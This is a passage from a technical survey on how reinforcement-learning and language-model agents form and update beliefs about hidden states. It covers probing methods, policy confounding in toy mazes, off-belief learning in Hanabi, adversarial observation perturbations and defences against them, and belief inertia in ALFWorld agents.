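A single win raises the estimated probability of winning from 0.50 to 0.67. If the win rates in training had instead clustered around one half, a single win might correctly raise the estimate only to 0.52. An agent trained on those machines would seem to update too slowly when tested on a machine that nearly always wins, even though it was using the prior that its training justified.

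After training, the agents behaved almost identically to the ideal agents. To compare their memories, Mikulik and colleagues trained one small neural network to translate the trained agent's memory into the ideal agent's counts, and another to do the reverse. They then checked whether each translated state matched the real one and whether it led to the same output.

The translated states matched well in nearly all tasks, but in many they matched about as well before the network had any training. Mikulik and colleagues suspected a "reservoir effect". A recurrent network with random weights still mixes each input into its hidden state, which therefore keeps traces of the whole history. A powerful enough translator can then do the inference itself by computing the counts from those traces.

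### Measuring information about the belief

Lambrechts and colleagues followed networks throughout training, which shows how much training adds. They used recurrent Q-learning, in which the network estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

Lambrechts and colleagues used two environments. In the T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor and receives a single signal indicating whether the treasure lies up or down at the far junction, so it has to remember the signal until it gets there. In Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a landscape with only a noisy reading of its altitude, and in a harder version it doesn't know which way it is facing. The researchers computed the exact belief for the T-Maze and approximated it with a particle filter for Mountain Hike.

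They measured the mutual information between the hidden state h and the belief b, which is the average of

log₂( p(h, b) ÷ (p(h) × p(b)) )

where p(h, b) is the probability of the two occurring together. It is zero if the memory reveals nothing about the belief, and each additional bit is worth the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Computing it exactly for a neural network's memory is impractical, so they trained another network to find a lower bound.

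A T-Maze with a corridor of length 50 has 51 positions and two possible treasure locations, which makes 102 states. An agent with the best policy visits them equally often, so its memory can hold at most log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, of information about the belief. The best agents' memories held about 6.5 bits. With a corridor of length 100, the maximum was 7.66 bits and the best agents reached about 7.0. No agent whose memory held less than 5 bits achieved the maximum reward in either maze. When 30% of moves went in a random direction, the best agents' memories held at least 4.5 bits.

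Mutual information and reward both increased during training. The table shows how closely they were related across five types of recurrent network.

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, length 50, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

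These correlations don't show that better beliefs caused the higher rewards, since longer training could improve both. In the easier Mountain Hike, where the rank correlation was 0.30, mutual information was a poor predictor of which of two networks would do better.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, along with noisy readings of them. As training went on, the networks' memories held more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the memory still held more bits about them than about the relevant variables, because there was much more to know about the irrelevant ones.

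An agent can have a high total even if it has forgotten the one fact it needs. In the shorter T-Maze, an agent that always knew its position but had forgotten where the treasure was would still have log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits. Some agents with perfect scores may have had less, but this agent would choose the right direction only half the time.

Mutual information also can't show whether an agent overweights its prior. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem starts with a belief of 0.50 that the tiger is on the left, and changes its log odds by only half the correct amount after each reading. After two "left" readings, its belief is 0.85 instead of 0.97. Its memory still holds everything needed to compute the correct belief, because each of its beliefs corresponds to exactly one correct belief. The mutual information is therefore as high as it would be for a perfect agent. Any decoder that learns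 its own conversion from memory to belief can mask this error by learning to convert 0.85 to 0.97.

### Do networks store beliefs or histories?

The networks in Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, took no actions and learned only to predict reward. The tasks came from mouse experiments in which an odour precedes a drop of liquid by 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. The reward always arrives in one task, but in the other it fails to arrive on 10% of trials, so a longer wait makes it more likely that no reward is coming. If no reward has arrived by the time 95% of them would have, the probability that one is still coming has dropped from 0.90 to 0.31.

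So a late reward in the second task contradicts a belief that has grown during the wait. Hennig and colleagues compared the networks' prediction errors (how much better or worse things turned out than the network had predicted) with those of a model that computes the exact belief. After training, the two were nearly identical, and in the second task both grew with the delay. However, late rewards were a regular part of training, so this result doesn't show how the networks would respond to a new kind of surprise.

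Hennig and colleagues also decoded the beliefs with a linear readout. This readout only sums the network's activities with fixed weights, so it can do much less of the inference itself. It explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs in the first task and 67% in the second. Smaller networks had memories that resembled beliefs less, but they predicted reward about as well. The activity of some untrained networks also supported accurate predictions and partly resembled beliefs, but only in trained networks did the activity change over time as beliefs do.

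Kuo and colleagues extended the two-way translation method to more tasks, including the tiger problem. Translating beliefs into memories reveals more than the reverse. For example, "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both produce a belief of 0.97, so an agent that stored only its belief would have the same memory after either sequence. If the agent stored its history instead, the two memories would differ, and it would be impossible to determine from 0.97 alone which one the agent had.

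This translation worked poorly for the recurrent layers of trained agents, even when the agents earned nearly the best possible reward. Their memories contained more than the belief. The extra detail could matter when a reading contradicts the belief, because an agent that distinguishes between two equivalent histories might revise its belief after only one of them.

The agents that learned to predict observations came closer to storing only the belief, at least in the bottleneck layer. In the hardest version of the tiger problem, with a moving tiger and a less accurate sensor, only these agents approached the best possible reward. Kuo and colleagues concluded that the gains came mainly from learning to predict, because also training the memory on reward didn't improve the results further.

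### Belief geometry in transformers

Another line of research began with transformers trained to predict the next token, without any reward. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3, a process with three hidden states. A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Using a linear readout, the paper found this fractal in the residual stream, the numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer.

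There is a simple reason to expect a linear readout to work, which *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) sets out for a transformer trained on poker games. For any possible next observation x,

P(x | history) = Σₛ b(s) × P(x | s)

where b(s) is the belief in state s. A prediction is a weighted sum of the beliefs, so a network that stores beliefs can produce its predictions by simple addition.

Because of the same relationship, a readout may only be recovering the belief from the network's prediction. In the tiger problem, the probability that the next reading will be "left" is 0.15 + 0.70b, where b is the belief in "left", so anyone who knows this probability can calculate b, whether or not the network stores it separately. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that beliefs can also be calculated from predictions in Mess3, so no linear readout can distinguish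 beliefs from next-token predictions in that task.

That study therefore tested existing language models on 40 processes, supplied only through long sequences in the prompt. For many of these processes, the next-token prediction reveals only part of the belief. The researchers measured how much more information about beliefs they could decode from the models than from their controls, and this difference rose and fell with the amount theory predicted. This is much better evidence that the models track hidden states. But the measurements began only after 15,000 tokens, when the models had settled, so they don't show what happens if the process changes.

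Transformers may also separate forming a belief from using it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a study of transformers trained on constrained random walks, in which one stage of the computation summarised the history and another turned that summary into a prediction. The summary was the same across different versions of the task. If language-model agents are organised similarly, an agent could summarise its history correctly but fail to use the summary at a later stage.

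### Whether agents use the beliefs that researchers decode

A decoder shows that information is present in an agent's memory, but the policy may ignore it. Asking a language model yes-or-no questions has the same weakness, because the model's answer may not determine its next action.

Gupta and colleagues show how large this gap can be. They gave agents a correct or closely approximated belief and varied how it was encoded for the policy. In one task, the hidden state is a whole number from 1 to 50, and each noisy observation has the same parity as that number. The agent receives the exact probability of every number and has to name the right one, so its best strategy is to pick the most probable. Agents trained on reward alone succeeded at most 57% of the time, whichever encoding they received.

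The agents had a correct belief and enough information to act on it, so they failed because of how they processed the belief. Pretraining the encoder helped, but how much depended on the pretraining task. A Set Transformer encoder reached 22% when trained on reward alone, 62% after learning to reconstruct the set of guesses, and 87% after learning to output the probability of each number.

A search-and-rescue task shows that an encoding can preserve the belief well and still be hard to use. The agent receives a map of where radio signals from five survivors tend to come from. After the Set Transformer was pretrained to reconstruct this map, agents were nearly perfect at visiting all five survivors. The same pretraining helped little when agents had to go straight to the survivor who transmitted least often, although the map contained that information too.

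Kuo and colleagues describe an agent, trained on reward alone, that gathered information but didn't use it reliably. It faced ten slot machines, one of which paid 5 points while the others paid 1. An eleventh machine paid at most 1 point, but its payout identified the best machine, so 0.3 meant machine three. The agent learned to try the eleventh machine first, but it didn't consistently go on to the machine that the payout indicated. Its bottleneck layer also showed no clear representation of which machine was best, so the agent may never have turned the payout into a usable belief. An agent that learned to predict observations solved the task.

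Better estimates of the state also don't guarantee better performance across tasks. Song and colleagues trained models to estimate the hidden state from short and long windows of observations, and measured how much the estimates differed. They differed most for the simulated dog, which suggests that a short window lost the most information there. Yet reinforcement learning with a short window came closer to the best achievable reward on the dog than on the walker or the humanoid.

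A more direct test is to change an agent's belief and watch what it does. In the tiger problem, an experimenter could edit the agent's memory so that the decoded belief falls from 0.97 to 0.85. An agent that uses this belief should then listen again instead of opening the door. If it opens the door anyway, its policy either relies on something else in memory or does not respond to the change.

The output test by Mikulik and colleagues comes close to this. They translated the ideal agent's state into the network's form and calculated what the network would do from there. The resulting outputs closely resembled the network's original ones, so the information in the ideal state was enough to reproduce most of the network's behaviour. This is better evidence than decoding alone that the network uses this information, but it covers only the kinds of history on which they tested the network.

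### Beyond the training conditions

Most of these experiments tested networks in the environments where they had trained. Lambrechts and colleagues also made some agents choose some or all of their actions at random, which produces histories that a trained policy would rarely encounter. Mutual information still increased during training, even when every action was random, but it was lower with more randomness. But the maze and the sensors still followed the same rules, and no observation was false.

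Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a moving-tiger task with a sensor that was right 70% of the time, then tested them with one that was right 80% of the time. The agent that had learned to predict observations scored −15.9 on average, close to the best possible, while the agent trained on reward alone scored −25.6. This is good evidence that the first agent's memory was more adaptable, but it doesn't show that the agent detected the sensor's improvement. Each reading should multiply the odds that the tiger is on the reported side by 2.3 with the old sensor and by 4 with the new one. An agent that kept using 2.3 would be too cautious, but it would lose little reward because the penalty for listening is small compared with the penalty for meeting the tiger. A sensor that became less accurate, or began to report the wrong side, would be a harder test.

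*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that even a perfectly trained, Bayes-optimal agent acts as though it knew how uncertain it should be, and does not become more careful when a situation is unfamiliar. The paper modifies meta-training so that agents do respond to unfamiliarity. Without such a change, an agent that is Bayes-optimal on every training task may apply its old prior with full confidence where that prior no longer holds.

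Another risk is that an agent loses information that was irrelevant in training. Suppose a T-Maze agent also receives a signal at the start indicating whether the door behind it is locked, and the door never matters in training. A recurrent network trained on reward will tend to drop this signal. If the agent later has to leave through the door, its memory may no longer contain the signal, in which case it will have to rely on whatever its training led it to assume. Learning to predict observations would protect the signal only if the door affected something the agent later observed in training. A transformer might still have the signal in its window, but it would not have been trained to look it up. Either agent would seem to keep its prior despite the evidence, because the evidence never became part of its belief.

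## Behavioural tests: changed environments and false observations

An agent's memory can hold the right information without affecting what the agent does, so some researchers test behaviour directly. They train an agent until it does well, change one thing so that an assumption it relies on becomes false, and compare its behaviour with that of an agent that updates correctly. The agents in this section learned from scratch, without a language model.

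Most of these tests measure only reward. A drop in reward shows that something went wrong, but not whether the agent missed an observation, kept its old belief, or revised the belief but still acted as before.

Even an agent that updates correctly would fail after some changes. If an experimenter rewires the tiger sensor so that it points to the wrong side 85% of the time, an agent that applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but with the old sensor model, will open the tiger's door in about 97% of games. A cleaner test uses an unusual situation where the rules the agent trained under still imply the right answer.

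### A maze where the route gives away the goal

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built such a test, the Frozen T-Maze, in *Bad Habits*. A green or purple signal, visible only at the start, shows the agent which of two goals at the far end is correct. Reaching the correct goal earns 1 point, reaching the wrong one loses 1 point, and each step loses 0.1. The agent sees its location at every step, and its network receives a stack of the last ten observations. The shortest routes take about eight steps, so the signal is normally still in the input when the agent approaches the goals.

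A trained agent takes an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. Once it always does this, it can choose the right goal from its location alone, so it needs the signal only for its first move.

For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that saw green and slipped down should still head for the green goal. The signal means the same thing as before, and the agent could have walked the same route in the original maze, so the correct belief is just as certain.

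They trained agents with two algorithms, PPO and a deep Q-network (DQN). PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from attempts made by the current policy. DQN estimates the value of each action and learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes attempts by earlier versions of the policy. They averaged the results over ten training runs and plotted the returns (total rewards) as curves.

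The PPO agent's returns at first rose both with and without ice. After it settled on its two routes, its return on the ice began to fall, while its return in the original maze stayed high. The agent had partly learned to cope with the ice, then lost that ability through further training. A DQN agent with a buffer of 100,000 experiences still earned the highest possible return in both versions long after it had settled on a policy.

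To check that the PPO agent ignored the signal, Suau and colleagues swapped green for purple in its stack of observations, changed nothing else, and measured how much its action probabilities shifted. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start. Unlike a comparison of returns, this test identifies an observation that the policy receives but doesn't use. It doesn't measure belief, though, because an early layer of the network might encode the signal even if later layers don't use it.

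### Policy confounding

Suau and colleagues call the cause policy confounding. The correlation between path and goal exists only because the agent itself habitually takes the matching path. To define this precisely, let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent takes into account, such as its location. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

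or if the corresponding probabilities of the next Φ differ. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. On the right, "do" means that someone sets Φ(s) from outside, so that every state with the same Φ(s) becomes possible, including those the policy never visits. An agent that walks to the green goal by habit always earns 1 point there. An agent placed at the green goal might earn 1 point or lose 1, depending on the signal.

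The agent's location is evidence about the signal because the agent could see the signal when it chose its path. If the two colours are equally common and the agent takes the matching path with probability q, then the probability that the signal was green, given that the agent took the upper path, is also q. The path carries no information if the agent moves at random (q = 0.5), but is almost as informative as the signal if the agent is fully trained (q close to 1). When the agent slips on the ice, this inference fails because its location no longer reflects its choice. An agent that correctly tracked both the signal and the slip would not be misled.

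Two other small environments produced the same pattern. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It always starts near the key in training, so it learns to treat being near the door as proof that it has the key. This assumption was false when Suau and colleagues started it near the door. In Diversion, the agent can see everything it needs, including which of two rows it is in. Its usual route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore which row it is in and fails when a diversion forces it into the bottom one.

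Training on more varied experience reduced the problem. DQN became vulnerable in the icy maze when its buffer held only the last 10,000 experiences, because these came from very similar policies. Even with this small buffer, it was no longer vulnerable if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random. PPO was also robust in the maze when random moves replaced 20% of its actions during training. The same noise helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

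### How training can preserve or break a habit

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up, helps explain why noise isn't always enough. It uses a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key, so an agent that heads for the door without it is ignoring a current, accurate observation. The agent earns 1 point for opening the door with the key and nothing for opening it without the key, and it loses 0.01 points with each step.

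Suau calculated how often an agent at location 6, next to the door, would have the key. He also calculated the advantage of moving right to the door, assuming that the critic sees only the agent's location. (The advantage, as in PPO, is the return minus what the critic predicts.)

| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of "right" with the key | Advantage of "right" without it |
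|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it reaches location 6. A perfect agent with 20% of its moves replaced by random ones chooses the better of the two actions 90% of the time, as in the last row. This agent would almost never be at the door without the key, so it would have very little chance to learn that the key matters.

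The advantage columns show how training can compensate. Visits with the key have almost no effect once they are routine, while a single visit without the key greatly weakens "move right at location 6". If each update were instead proportional to the Q-value, the expected total reward after an action, moving right would always get a weight of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The common visits with the key would keep strengthening the move, and the rare visits without the key would do nothing to weaken it.

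Suau proved that this holds generally. If P is the probability of a particular state and action among all those the agent treats as alike, and Q̃ is the average value of the others, then

A = (1 − P) × (Q − Q̃)

The factor 1 − P shrinks as a situation becomes more habitual. But the formula can amplify only cases that occur, so if the agent never reaches the door without the key, it has no large advantage to learn from.

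In all three worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and changed versions, whereas those trained on Q-values did poorly in the changed ones. This seems to conflict with the earlier failures, since PPO normally uses advantages. Suau suggests that those failures came from a routine step in most PPO programs, which rescales the advantages in each batch of training data and so removes the difference in size. Switching this step on made agents fail in the changed Key2Door. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the maze.

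These are toy worlds designed to expose the problem, and Suau explicitly draws no conclusions about more complex ones. Suau and colleagues do cite some signs of it in earlier experiments, where game-playing agents relied on the timer or on background clouds, and agents controlling simulated bodies failed when they started in unfamiliar postures. These results are also about behaviour, and Suau and colleagues propose policy confounding as the explanation.

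Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) found in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* that training on extra states can help agents in new situations, even if those states are irrelevant to the current task, but can also reduce accuracy. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an experiment with four useful features and eight that are only correlated with reward. After training, the researchers replace the eight with noise. Their remedy is to give the policy only the four useful features, so the designer must already know which those are. This wouldn't help in the icy maze, where the agent needs both its location and the signal.

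### Meta-trained agents outside their usual tasks

Meta-trained agents can fail in a similar way if a new task is unlike those in training. Take again an agent trained on slot machines whose win rates cluster around one half, and suppose that the ideal estimate after w wins and l losses is

(w + 12) ÷ (w + l + 24)

The experimenter then gives the agent a machine that wins 90% of the time. After 9 wins in 10 plays, the ideal agent with this prior estimates 0.62, and after 90 wins in 100 plays it estimates 0.82. If the win rates in training had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimates would be 0.83 and 0.89. An estimate of 0.62 is therefore correct for this agent after 10 plays but far too low after 100, so an experimenter who stops the test early can't distinguish a justified prior from a failure to learn.

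If no machine in training won more than 60% of the time, the ideal agent assigns zero prior probability to higher win rates, so its estimate can never exceed 60%.

Evidence from such tests is limited. In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues compared meta-trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones only on the kinds of task the meta-trained agents had trained on. In 2025, Kuo and colleagues tried only a mild change, a more accurate sensor in the tiger task. Neither study shows what a meta-trained agent does when familiar evidence begins to mean something different.

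### Partners with different conventions

The meaning of evidence changes when an agent gets a new partner in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and try to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a shared token to give a hint about the colour or number of a partner's cards. The maximum score is 25. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a wrong card, and in the usual scoring, losing all three gives a score of zero.

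The hidden state is the player's own hand, and a hint is an observation with two kinds of content. If a partner says that a card is green, then it is green. But if the partner gives colour hints only for cards that are ready to play, the player can also infer that the card is playable. The update is

P(hand | hint) ∝ P(hand) × P(hint | hand, partner's policy)

The last factor depends on the partner. Suppose 30% of green cards are currently playable, and the agent trained with a partner that was nine times as likely to hint at a playable green card as at an unplayable one. A green hint from that partner should raise the agent's belief that the card is playable to 0.79. If a new partner gives colour hints without regard to playability, the belief should stay at 0.30. An agent that still goes to 0.79 has updated on the hint but used the old partner's likelihoods.

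The usual training method, self-play, encourages this mistake because the agent practises with copies of itself and they develop private conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, which has no built-in meaning, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. Agents trained by self-play used the light. But some training runs settled on "on means cat" and others on "on means dog", so agents from different runs scored +10 in about half their pairings and −10 in the rest.

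Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret actions without such conventions. It begins with a fixed policy π₀. At each step, the agent interprets all past actions as if π₀ had chosen them, and picks the action that will be best if everyone follows the new policy π₁ from then on. In symbols, the value of a player's situation h is

V(h) = average of V^π₁(τ), with τ drawn from P(τ | h, π₀)

where τ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. If π₀ acts at random, its choice of hint reveals nothing about the hand, so the agent learns only the literal content. In the pet game, Alice then pays to show Bob the pet, and the pair scores 5 points even if they trained separately.

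The assumption about the future also matters, because an agent that expected its partner to keep acting at random would have no reason to give it information. Hu and colleagues explain that supplying an ordinary agent with literal beliefs as an input wouldn't be enough, because agents could still develop conventions on top of those beliefs.

The method can be repeated, using each level's policy as π₀ for the next. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner chose past actions as a level-1 player would, so it can draw modest inferences from them. In theory each level has a single solution, so separately trained agents should arrive at the same policy.

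Hu and colleagues tested this with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. They compared off-belief learning with SAD, a self-play method, and Other-Play, which stops agents from basing conventions on interchangeable features of the game, such as the five colours. They also paired each agent with a program trained to imitate human players.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
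|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agents scored about 3 points lower in self-play because they didn't use conventions, but their scores barely dropped when they changed partners. By level 4, the agents had recovered those points and still scored nearly as well with unfamiliar partners as in self-play.

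SAD's collapse is an extreme case. Its agents had a different network design from the others, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes another self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that Other-Play agents still did better than self-play agents when paired with people. Doing fairly well with separately trained copies doesn't guarantee that an agent will do well with a different kind of partner.

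The scores with the imitator are also hard to interpret, because the imitator isn't a strong player. In three-player games, teams of only imitators averaged 17.46, so the 14.09 that off-belief agents averaged with an imitator may not be far from the best possible score.

Hu and colleagues also found that, at level 1, players knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played, a much larger share than for the other agents. This is indirect evidence that the level-1 agents acted on literal information. Cross-play scores can't show whether an agent would notice that its partner doesn't fit its assumptions. Off-belief learning reduces the harm from a wrong assumption by using a safer one from the start. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture how people can adapt to each other during a game.

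Cross-play usually pairs agents that differ only in their random seed, but two real teams would also write different programs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 176 Other-Play agents with 22 variants of the program for a game called Yokai, and kept the 11 variants that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, so varying only the seed seems to be a fair test of Other-Play in that game. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of off-belief learning.

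*The Convention Gap* computes exactly what a player should believe from the literal content of hints and checks whether play departs from it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the levels of off-belief learning to locate the conventions in a policy. Both still examine policies rather than a readout of belief, but unlike a score alone, they compare play with an explicit standard.

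### Agents that believe false observations

The agents described so far gave too little weight to an accurate observation or misread it. An agent can also trust an observation that it should doubt. In a state-perturbation attack, an attacker tries to lower the agent's reward by altering its observations, each by at most ε, without changing the environment itself.

Sun and Zheng (2024) ran such attacks on trained agents in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an ordinary DQN agent scored 21 without an attack. When the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 of its range, the agent scored −21. In the road-crossing game Freeway, its score fell from 34 to 0. The agent had learned only from unaltered images, so training had never rewarded it for discounting its observations.

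Sun and Zheng's defence uses the agent's history to narrow down where it could really be. The agent keeps a set M of possible true states, and updates it in two steps:

predict: M′ = every state reachable from M by the last action

correct: new M = M′ ∩ every state within ε of the new observation

The symbol ∩ means that only states in both sets remain. This resembles the POMDP update but uses sets instead of probabilities. Suppose an agent on a line knows that its position reading may be off by up to 2. It reads 5, so it is somewhere from 3 to 7. It moves one place right, so the range becomes 4 to 8. If the next reading is 9, the true position must be between 7 and 11. Only 7 and 8 fit both ranges, so the agent can rule out 9, even though its sensor has just reported it.

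The agent then acts pessimistically, choosing the action whose worst outcome over all the states in M is best. Computing M exactly is impractical in large environments, so Sun and Zheng approximate it with a recurrent network that keeps a set of guesses, as a particle filter does. For video games, they use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn each altered image back into plausible originals. Here the agent relies mainly on the diffusion model's training on normal images, and less on its own history.

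They tested the parts separately, under strong attacks in a simple grid world and in Pong.

| Agent | Grid world | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −53 | −21 |
| Pessimism only | −71 | −21 |
| State estimate only | 46 | 18.8 |
| Both | 176 | 19.3 |

In Pong, restoring the image accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In the grid world, where most false positions look valid, the agent needed both parts. These results are averages over only ten episodes, and the grid-world score with the state estimate alone varied widely, with a standard deviation of 134. The table reports rewards, so it doesn't show how accurate the agent's estimates were.

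Reward can also be misleading. An earlier defence called WocaR-DQN scored 21.6 in Freeway under the strongest attack, better than it did under some weaker ones. Sun and Zheng found that it always moved forward, whatever it saw. This worked better against the attack than trusting the observations, as the ordinary DQN did, but the agent would also ignore accurate observations.

### Why one fixed weighting can't serve both cases

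The two kinds of error seem to call for opposite remedies, more weight on observations in one case and less in the other. Some agents really do have a fixed weight. Wang and Tan, in *Deep Recurrent Belief Propagation Network for POMDPs* (2021), built one that combines a prediction with a noisy reading. When the state is a single number that the sensor reports directly, their update becomes

new estimate = prediction + F × (reading − prediction)

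F = P ÷ (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor noise. The more noise the agent expects, the less a reading moves it. Wang and Tan learned both variances in training and kept them constant in their experiments, so F was the same at every step unless part of the reading was missing.

Suppose the agent predicts that the state is 0 but observes 10. Either the state has changed to 10, or it is still 0 and the observation is false. The agent has the same prediction and observation in both cases, so it makes the same update.

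| Weight F | Error if the state has jumped | Error if the reading is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

The two errors always add up to 10, so changing F only shifts error from one case to the other. In a heavy-tailed model, the weight can vary with the size of the disagreement, but it still depends on an assumption made in advance about whether jumps or false readings are more common.

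An agent can use further readings to tell a jump from a false reading. Suppose the state jumps once in 1,000 steps, and one reading in 100 is false. After one reading of 10, a false reading is ten times as likely as a jump. If the next reading is also 10, the alternative to a jump is two false readings in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 even if false readings are always 10. A jump is now about ten times as likely. The agent should therefore change its estimate very little after the first reading and a lot after the second, which it cannot do with a constant F.

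This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the sensor is stuck, or an attacker controls it, a second reading of 10 adds no evidence, and the odds still favour a fault by ten to one. The agent then needs a source the attacker doesn't control, or an action whose result would differ depending on whether the reading is true or false.

An agent can also use its history to distinguish situations that look identical at a single moment. Suppose the Key2Door agent had a key sensor that was wrong 1% of the time, and its usual experience led it to expect to have the key at location 6 with probability 0.999. If the sensor then reported no key, Bayes' rule with that prior would give only a 9% chance that the key was missing. But if the agent remembered starting this episode near the door and never passing the key, that memory would replace its usual prior. It would be practically certain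 that the key was missing and have no reason to doubt the sensor.

Sun and Zheng's method uses history in this way, but it depends on knowing which movements are possible. The agent on a line had a predicted range of 4 to 8, but suppose something has moved it to 11. A reading of 9 is within the allowed error of 11, but the rule that earlier protected the agent from a false reading now makes it conclude that it is at 7 or 8, which rules out its true position. Sun and Zheng conjecture that no single fixed policy is best against every type of attack, and they suggest adapting a trained policy to the actual attack with data collected during use.

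## Belief probes: language-model agents before and after contradicting evidence

Rewards and actions rarely reveal what an agent believed when it ignored an observation. But a researcher can pause a language-model agent's run, ask the agent about the hidden state, and compare its answers from before and after the contradicting evidence. Of three 2026 studies that tracked such agents' beliefs, two found that the agents revised their beliefs too little and one found that they revised them too much.

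### Reading a belief from a yes-or-no answer

Wang and colleagues used ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. They took the history of a run up to some point, added a question such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and gave this text to the agent's own model. They recorded the model's logits for "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens.

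A model may lean towards "yes" or "no" because of how a question is worded. To correct for this, the researchers asked the same question without any history and subtracted the result:

β = (yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without it)

They then compared β with the true state of the game. If y is +1 when the true answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", the True Belief Value is

A = y × β

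A positive value means that the belief agrees with the true state, and a larger value in either direction suggests more confidence.

Suppose the agent has just read that there is a knife on the table and is then asked whether there is one. With the history, the model gives "yes" a logit of 2.0 and "no" a logit of 2.6, a difference of −0.6. Without the history, the logits are 1.5 and 1.8, a difference of −0.3. So β is −0.6 − (−0.3) = −0.3. Because the true answer is "yes", the True Belief Value is also −0.3, and the agent's belief counts as wrong. If the difference with the history had been −0.2, the True Belief Value would have been +0.1, and the belief would have counted as correct even though "no" was still the more likely answer.

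To check the probe, Wang and colleagues compared its output with what the agents wrote next about the same object in 100 sampled cases. The probe's output matched the agent's next thought 96% of the time when that thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes". The probe therefore predicts an agent's written reasoning well, but this doesn't show that the same belief determines the agent's actions.

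### When the belief goes wrong

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases of observational neglect from agents trained by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. In each case, the agent had just received an observation but ignored it in its reasoning. They probed the relevant belief before the action, between the action and the resulting observation, and after the observation.

Before the action, the average True Belief Value was close to zero, so the agents had no strong belief either way. The value became clearly negative after the action, then rose slightly when the agents received the observation but stayed negative. Both kinds of agent showed this pattern, which Wang and colleagues named belief inertia.

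In the knife example, the agent decides to go to the table, comes to expect no knife there, reads that there is one, and still leans towards "no". Its initial expectation may have been reasonable, since a knife could be in many places and most tables won't have one. But it should have changed its belief after reading the game's description.

The chart of these results runs only from −0.4 to 0.1. If the logits are unscaled, −0.4 corresponds to odds of about 1.5 to 1 for the wrong answer. Some beliefs may have been much stronger than the average, but the average doesn't suggest that the typical agent was nearly certain.

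The last measurement is also less informative than it seems, because the researchers chose cases in which the agent ignored the observation in its next thought. Their own check had shown that the probe's reading nearly always matches the next thought, so a wrong belief after the observation was to be expected. The earlier measurements are more informative because they suggest that the mistaken belief formed around the time of the action rather than much earlier in the run.

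For the same reason, the 100 cases show what neglect looks like, but not how often it happens. They also can't show how often an agent expects the wrong thing, reads the observation and corrects itself, because the selection excluded such cases.

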